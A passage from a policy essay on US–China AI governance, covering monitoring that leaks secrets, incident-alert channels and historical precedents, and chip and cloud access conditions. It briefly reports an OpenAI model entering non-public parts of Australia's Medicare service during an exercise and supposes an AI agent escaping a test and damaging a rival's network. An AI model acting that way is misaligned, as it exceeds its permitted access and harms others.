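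The paper's authorship matters because a method that only Americans had tested would give Beijing little reassurance. There is interest in technical checks in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for records that reveal tampering and for cryptographic evidence that discloses nothing about a model's weights or data. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. The governments agreed in September to continue that dialogue, Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others and that officials and companies would have to help test them.

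*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It considered verification much less promising for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Vaynman and Volpe also expect military AI to be among the hardest technologies to control.

### When better monitoring means better spying

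Daley worries most that progress in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. A series of basic reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, and keep them for years until better AI extracted more from them. The inspected state has to consider what its rival's future systems will be able to infer, as well as what inspectors can see now.

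Fear of spying creates a feedback loop. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the loop by finding more secrets in the same data and by changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

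In the invented version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a small change might rule out a deal. At the lowest level of access that deterred cheating, exploiting what inspectors learned was worth 30 and keeping the deal was worth 40. If better analysis yields a third more secrets for the same chance of catching a cheat, the 30 rises to 40, leaving no room for agreement. But if it improves detection faster than spying, the room for agreement grows. Which of these happens depends on what information the monitoring equipment releases, which engineers can influence.

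Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For the invented site, a filtered answer might be only that no undeclared run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP this quarter, without chip counts, schedules or power curves. Engineers would have to test how much such answers reveal when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the replies. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

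A filter can hold back only so much information, because some checks must run during training, when the information is most sensitive. These checks can't wait, since a report that arrives after a state has trained and copied a forbidden model comes too late to be a warning. Daley proposes that American and Chinese specialists start testing candidate systems together, in short cycles and unofficially if necessary, to find out what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A panel that both sides trust would privately examine possible ways of cheating and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Critics who claimed that a state could evade the checks would then have to address the test results, and anyone demanding more access would have to support the demand with evidence.

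## Hotlines, incident notices and reciprocal steps between rivals

Governments that refuse inspection may still agree to send each other incident notices, which are prompt messages about an accident or other dangerous event. The sender decides what a notice reveals, so it avoids the risk that an inspector will see something it never meant to show. A notice can also protect its sender, because a rival that sees only the damage may mistake an accident for an attack.

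AI has begun to cause accidents that a government could misread in this way. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or espionage.

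### When a warning is worth sending

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and damages a network in a rival country. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the rival finds the damage without having been told, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will retaliate, which would do the agent's home country 1,000 units of harm. Sending a notice lowers that chance to 2 per cent, but does 50 units of harm through embarrassment and what it reveals about the agent. The expected harm from sending the notice is therefore 70 units. The expected harm from staying silent is 100 units if the rival is certain to find the damage, but only 20 if the rival has a one in five chance of finding it. The country does better by sending the notice only if the rival is more than 70 per cent likely to find the damage anyway.

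A state that gets better at detecting intrusions gives its rivals more reason to admit them. Accidents that nobody abroad can detect will probably go unreported.

The rival must also believe the notice, but an attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose the rival thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If every attacker would also claim an accident, the rival learns nothing from the claim. But a notice could include information the rival needs to stop the agent, such as the accounts and addresses the agent is using. If every country with a real accident would share this information but only one attacker in ten would, receiving it should raise the rival's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 91 per cent. The content of a notice may therefore matter more than how quickly it arrives.

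AI incident notices can reveal capabilities that rivals may try to match, a risk that most nuclear notices, such as news of a reactor leak, do not carry. News that an agent broke into a well-defended network shows how capable the agent is, and could set off the kind of pursuit that Ding models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Instructions for stopping an agent might qualify, since they need not explain how the developer trained it.

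### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September.

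| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists the AI agreement seventh. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless for now,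 but it could matter once officials write a definition, because "super intelligence" might seem to exclude accidents with ordinary models.

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had spoken of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. The two governments can discuss misuse by criminals more easily than accidents, because neither has to admit a fault of its own.

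Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Bessent said in an interview afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report of the interview, mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

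It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange. The Korea Times read the White House's wording as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange took up part of an hour in which the leaders also discussed trade, and it probably involved little technical work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but new American limits on China's access to AI chips have strained relations.

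The governments have not said how the channel would work in practice. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

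If the threshold for using the channel were as high as the one in SB 53, the channel could go unused when it is most needed. California officials judged that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the SB 53 threshold, but an international channel ought to cover a similar attack on a Chinese company. Governments also depend on companies to tell them about accidents. Companies send their SB 53 reports to a California state office, so the US government could first hear about an incident from the Chinese government.

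### The record of four older agreements

Cold War rivals answered these questions of trigger and procedure in several ways.

| Agreement | Trigger | Terms | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either government judges it | Written messages over a dedicated line between the capitals | Leaders used it in several crises, beginning with the Middle East war of 1967 |
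| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Warships or military aircraft operating near each other | Keep clear, signal intentions, do not simulate attacks; navies review incidents every year | Fewer serious incidents, but Soviet ships deliberately struck two American ones in 1988 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, at once | No country admitted causing a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
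| US–Soviet missile-launch agreement, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine | At least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area | Russia said it would keep giving notice after it suspended New START in 2023 |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were there. Leaders could also send falsehoods over the hotline. In 1979, when President Carter protested about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev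 replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called the reply untruthful.

The naval agreement went further than a hotline by setting rules of conduct. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the agreement with helping to reduce serious incidents. Naval officers ran it and discussed complaints privately, which kept most disputes away from politicians. But rules against accidents do not stop deliberate acts, as when Soviet captains hit the American ships in the Black Sea in 1988 to enforce Moscow's view that the ships had no right to be there.

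Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The convention's main weakness is that the country responsible judges whether a release could matter abroad. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. In a 2019 study, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals and considered the Mayak nuclear complex the likely source, but Russia denied it. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the source was Mayak. Other countries were also unlikely to mistake the cloud for an attack, which removed a strong reason to warn them.

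Missile launches are the easiest events for rivals to announce to each other, because the launching state plans them, has no reason to be embarrassed by them, and knows that its rival's satellites will detect them anyway. China and the United States had no agreement to notify each other of launches in September 2024, when China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, but the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and welcomed it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to declare large training runs in advance, as Daley suggests, though outsiders can detect a training run less easily than a missile launch.

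A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after informing Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. A notice about an AI incident could fail in the same way if it reached a diplomat in Beijing but not the people defending Chinese networks.

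### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had trouble using the lines they already have. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take their calls. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his counterpart, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

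The two governments disagree about what such lines are for. Washington generally sees them as a safety measure, needed most when relations are bad, while Beijing has often withheld contact in protest. Some Chinese officers compare crisis procedures to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they think safer encounters would encourage American forces to operate near China's coast. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

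Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages would help form that habit, as they did on the 1963 hotline. Written notices have an advantage over calls because an official under orders not to talk can still read them.

The closest precedent for an AI channel is the line that the United States and Russia created in 2013 for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. That message was a complaint about the other side's conduct, and a state would find it much harder to admit its own accident.

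### Whether states report outbreaks

Disease outbreaks are a better test, because a government that reports one can expect to lose trade and tourists. The first known case of SARS, a deadly lung infection, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003 but kept understating its size. That April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals were treating far more patients than officials admitted. The government soon dismissed the health minister and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339. By July the disease had killed 774 people worldwide.

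The International Health Regulations of 2005 were the main response. A government has 24 hours after assessing an event to notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

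Governments must report every case of a few diseases, including SARS. The WHO may also act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm it. Countries that restrict trade or travel more than the WHO advises are supposed to justify doing so, but the regulations contain no penalties for excessive restrictions or for failing to report.

Emily Chan and colleagues, in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (2010), found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to the first public report fell from 40 days in 1996 to 19 in 2009. The improvement was gradual and began long before the revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, so better laboratories and the internet may explain much of it.

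Countries are still less willing to report when they expect to lose by it. Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) linked the prospect of trade and travel barriers to slower reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), by Ramanan Laxminarayan, Julian Reif and Anup Malani, examined two changes in African countries' incentives to report meningitis. After a 1987 epidemic associated with the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination rules, and fewer countries reported cases. After 1996, when a new scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, some countries that had not been reporting started to do so. Other things also changed in those years, but both times reporting moved in the direction expected from the incentives.

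Countries that were open about later outbreaks could also suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for detecting the variant quickly.

An AI channel could create the same problem. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped control, Washington might use the report to justify tighter chip controls, and other countries might ban the model. An agreement could bar both sides from basing sanctions on a notice, much as the FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA to punish a violation. The meningitis study suggests adding a reward, such as help in containing the incident. A government might still refuse both terms for accidents involving military systems.

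### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Rivals can also take matching steps without negotiating an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a small concession, carry it out regardless of the reply, and invite the other to match it. If the other did, larger steps could follow. No concession should leave the first side unable to defend itself.

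The best-known example of reciprocal steps came in the last months of the Soviet Union. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. By the middle of that year the United States had brought the weapons home, except for aircraft bombs it kept in Europe, and the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics had gone to Russia. By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons the two countries signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

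A failed coup in Moscow in August made the plan urgent. Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) describes how American officials prepared it in about three weeks, largely out of concern for the security of Soviet warheads. The withdrawals also required little sacrifice. With the Warsaw Pact gone, nuclear artillery in Germany had no obvious target, and many naval officers considered the weapons on their ships a burden. Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither risked much if the other cheated.

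The two sides also had little way to check on each other, because the pledges included no inspections or agreed counts and a small warhead is easy to hide in a depot. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock differed by thousands of warheads. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, while Russia insisted that it essentially had.

A unilateral step can also fail completely. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the move propaganda and continued testing, which it considered necessary for its weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In 1991, by contrast, Bush asked Gorbachev to give up weapons that both sides had begun to see as a liability.

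For AI, this suggests starting with practices that neither government values much but each fears in the other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, because neither military was known to want a machine making that decision. The pledge Bessent described in Shenzhen is broader, covering all major military operations, and may require giving up more as autonomous weapons improve. It would also be easier to reverse than the withdrawals of 1991. A government could remove the requirement for human approval with a software update, whereas returning nuclear shells to an army in Germany would take trucks, guards and time, and spies might notice.

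## Making openness a condition of trade, technology and markets

A party that controls something others need can grant access only to those who open themselves to checks, without waiting for rivals to match its concessions. Access adds to B, the benefit of being believed, and the threat of losing access adds to P, the penalty for hiding.

Suppose access is worth V to a company or state, which could get a share s of that value elsewhere. Its chance of access is g if it opens up and h if it stays closed. Openness then brings it an expected gain of

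**V × (1 − s) × (g − h)**

In the invented cases below, opening up costs 40 in lost secrets and legal exposure.

| Invented case | V | s | g | h | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes, firm conditions | 100 | 20% | 90% | 10% | 64 | Open up |
| A second supplier sells without conditions | 100 | 60% | 90% | 10% | 32 | Stay closed |
| Smuggling is easy | 100 | 20% | 90% | 50% | 32 | Stay closed |
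| Nobody says what would earn access | 100 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 24 | Stay closed |

Making openness a condition of access therefore requires a product with few substitutes, suppliers who all keep to the same terms, and a clear way to regain access. The United States had all three when it set out to break bank secrecy.

### The 30 per cent threat to foreign banks

For decades, banks in tax havens hid foreign customers' accounts from those customers' home tax authorities. More than 90 per cent of offshore financial wealth went unreported before the reforms, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026). The havens had little reason to change. *Coercion in international tax cooperation* (Hakelberg, 2016) argues that cooperation leaves them worse off and compensating them is politically difficult, so a great power has to force them. Austria and Luxembourg, for instance,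 vetoed a European directive on automatic exchange of information six times between 2009 and 2012, according to Hakelberg's book *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*.

The first attempt to force tax havens to be more open set a condition that was too easy to meet. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Every haven agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. But almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which helped nobody collect tax. The treaties also required a government to name a suspect before it could ask for information. The United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with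 undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, used confidential figures on deposits in 13 tax havens to see how customers responded to treaties between the havens and the customers' home countries. A treaty reduced the home country's deposits in the haven by about 11 per cent. The money mostly moved to havens that had no treaty with that country.

In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which put pressure on banks directly. A foreign bank that does not register and agree to report its American customers loses 30 per cent of certain payments it receives from the United States. A bank that received $200 million a year in such payments and earned $10 million from secret American accounts would lose $60 million by refusing to report, so it would report. If it received only $20 million in such payments, it would lose $6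 million, less than it earned from the secret accounts, and might refuse.

Banks had an unusually clear way to regain access. The US tax agency, the IRS, publishes a monthly list of approved institutions, and anyone paying a bank can rely on that list and pay a listed bank in full, as the agency's *FATCA information for foreign financial institutions and entities* explains. Some participating banks must also withhold 30 per cent of payments to banks that do not comply, so they share the work of enforcement.

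Governments that hosted international banks had to remove secrecy laws that kept account information from Washington. *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* (Hakelberg, 2017) points out that they could then no longer cite those laws when other countries asked for the same information. In 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange for all countries, and the next year the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the Common Reporting Standard. Under this standard, banks report foreigners' balances and investment income to their local tax authority, which sends the data each year to the customers' home countries. Most participants, including Switzerland, began exchanging data by 2018. In 2024 governments exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest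 advances* (2025).

### What happened to the hidden money

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated that deposits in havens fell by 11.5 per cent in the short term. An OECD paper, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, linked automatic exchange of information to an average fall of 22 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for exchange on request. But deposits are a poor measure of secrecy, because an owner can leave money abroad and start paying tax on it.

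Danish records give a better measure. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched some 650,000 foreign account reports a year to Danes' tax returns, wealth and bank transfers. They estimate that automatic exchange reduced the offshore tax gap by about 70 per cent, compared with what would have happened without it. Changes in owners' own behaviour closed about 60 per cent of the gap, as owners brought home about 40 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began declaring another 20 per cent. The tax office can now see a further 10 per cent, but would have to audit the owners to tax it. Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, and a poorer country might get less from the same data.

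Some foreign accounts still go unreported. When Danes moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign bank sent no report in nearly 30 per cent of cases. The OECD has rated 21 of the 108 jurisdictions it reviewed as non-compliant in practice. Some owners also switched to assets the standard doesn't cover. Parrinello reports that about 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property.

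Banks could also pass the duty to report to firms with less to lose. Leaked records from one Isle of Man bank showed that other firms were responsible for reporting 81 per cent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. Some of those firms belonged to the clients they were supposed to report on. Reporting on AI could have a similar weakness if a cloud company could let a customer's shell company report what the customer was doing.

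The largest gap is the United States, which never joined the common standard. Casi and colleagues found that after the standard arrived, deposits in havens were about $45 billion lower and foreign deposits in the United States were about $55 billion higher. This fits Hakelberg's finding that foreign capital flowed to the United States while havens lost it, though it does not prove that the same money moved. Denmark's data include some American reports, so Hakelberg slightly overstates the case in saying that the United States does not reciprocate automatic reporting at all. The United States could impose the condition because its market is so large, and that market then attracted people looking for somewhere the condition did not apply.

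### Blacklists, ozone and reactors

Governments have used the same method against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, lists states with weak controls. It asks members to take countermeasures against the worst. Its milder "grey list" carries no formal sanction, but banks and investors treat the countries on it as risky. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a listing. Listed countries often have other problems that could also reduce inflows, and the estimate can only partly adjust for these. A country leaves the list by completing an agreed plan and letting assessors visit to confirm that it has done so.

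Better laws do not guarantee better practice. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced the most pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Powerful states can also avoid the lists. The task force suspended Russia as a member in February 2023 but turned down Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it.

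The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans its members from trading those chemicals with non-members. A non-member could keep trading if it met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it, so the ban penalised countries that withheld their data as well as those that exceeded the limits. Each new member shrank the market open to those outside. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of losing trade was central to the treaty's success. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, though the trade ban was not the only reason. Members also created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and manufacturers found affordable replacements.

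The protocol's members report their own production, and some of those reports left out illegal manufacture. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples to report in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

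Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to acquire such weapons and accepting international inspection of their nuclear material. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, but acknowledge that alliances also limited the number of nuclear-armed states.

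Help with reactors can also bring a country closer to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, partly to obtain Soviet reactors, then left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

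Sanctions have a better record than the cases where they were imposed suggest. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that American sanctions since the late 1970s have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way but have deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead and were sanctioned were mostly those with little to lose. Anyone who judges conditions on AI by how the most defiant state responds could likewise underestimate their effect.

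### Chips, cloud computing and public contracts

Advanced AI chips look like a promising target for conditions. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and the factories that make them depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Europe already requires companies to document the AI models they sell there. Most proposals would instead attach conditions to the chips or the computing power they provide.

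The broadest American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was partly meant to give buyers access to advanced chips and models if they were willing to accept safety and security measures. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

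Narrower bargains have replaced it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. Since 15 January 2026 it has also been willing to consider sales to China of somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which it previously refused by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions for sales to China, which include third-party testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against remote use by others.

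The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would go further by requiring exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. Such a check reveals little about an owner's AI research, but Beijing has treated the idea as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

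Governments can also make openness a condition of what they buy. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require companies that sell them language models to provide basic documentation, such as an account of how a model works and its acceptable uses. The instruction carries out an order against ideological bias, so it does little to reveal evidence of catastrophic risk.

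The most ambitious proposal is also the closest to the Montreal Protocol. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues suggest an international body that would certify whether each state regulates AI adequately. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states or to sell those states chips and other inputs.

| Condition | What the buyer or seller must open to checks | Status in early December 2026 |
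|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Safety and security measures | Never enforced, now repealed |
| Chip sales to G42 and Humain | Security and use of the chips | Approved, with conditions |
| H200-class sales to China | Chips, customers and remote users | In force |
| Documentation for US federal contracts | Basic facts about a model | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Location of chips | Proposed |
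| Certification of states | National regulation of AI | Proposed |

The chip conditions in force are mostly meant to stop chips from reaching the wrong user. None requires a foreign developer to report its test results or accidents in return for computing power, though such conditions could in principle do so.

Stafford and Trager model a wider exchange, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the country that is behind gives up the most dangerous line of research. Cash would work less well, because a country that had received one large payment could resume the race, and a leader making regular payments would stop once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the other country close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. In their model, the exchange can survive imperfect monitoring. But when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap is neither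 too big nor too small, because a country far behind cannot compel the leader to share and one close behind would rather compete. Nobody has measured where the gap between the United States and China falls in that range.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau moved to close that gap on 19 November 2026. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

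Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a typical chip, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore leaves room for small customers but is far too low for practical frontier training.

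For Chinese developers, this rule is closer to a denial of access than to an offer. Officials will review licence applications case by case, but the summary of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no disclosure that would earn a licence. It says the aim is to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. A developer that published everything about its model would still be training the model that Washington wants to prevent. By contrast, a foreign bank facing the 30 per cent tax could read exactly what it had to report to avoid the tax.

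The rule does offer everyone else access in exchange for openness. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk that chips will be diverted, but American-owned buyers there are exempt if the seller files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls. Enforcement will matter. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had already obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without the required licences.

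A real offer to Chinese developers might grant a licence to any company that declared its largest training runs in advance and whose cloud provider sent verified totals of its computing use to a body both governments trusted. Washington would have to accept stronger Chinese models in exchange for knowing about them. Cloud access suits this bargain better than chip sales in one respect, because a provider can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, while chips are hard to recall once sold. The risk of being cut off would also make a Chinese company wary of building its business on rented American computers.

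### Whether pressure makes rivals self-sufficient

The usual objection is that pressure leads rivals to build their own supply, which raises s in the formula and reduces the leverage behind every later demand. Beijing has pushed for domestic supply. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. When Washington opened the way for H200 sales two months later, Chinese customs officials at first told agents that the chip could not enter the country, though Beijing soon approved some imports.

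China can also answer with conditions of its own, because it dominates the supply of rare-earth metals. A supplier that depends on its customer for something else will struggle to keep its conditions in place for long. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. The following month it suspended them, and the United States suspended for one year a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*.

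Defenders of the controls reply that China was seeking self-sufficiency long before the controls began, and that its chip makers remain far behind. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and only 2 per cent as much in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. The forecast is a year old and McGuire supports the controls, but Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres also suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet all their needs.

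Both sides can be right, because American leverage looks strong for the next few years and may weaken after that. That is a reason to use it soon to establish something that would outlast it, such as a shared habit of reporting large training runs. Denying access outright uses up the leverage without obtaining any information, though it may still gain time, which is what its supporters mainly want.

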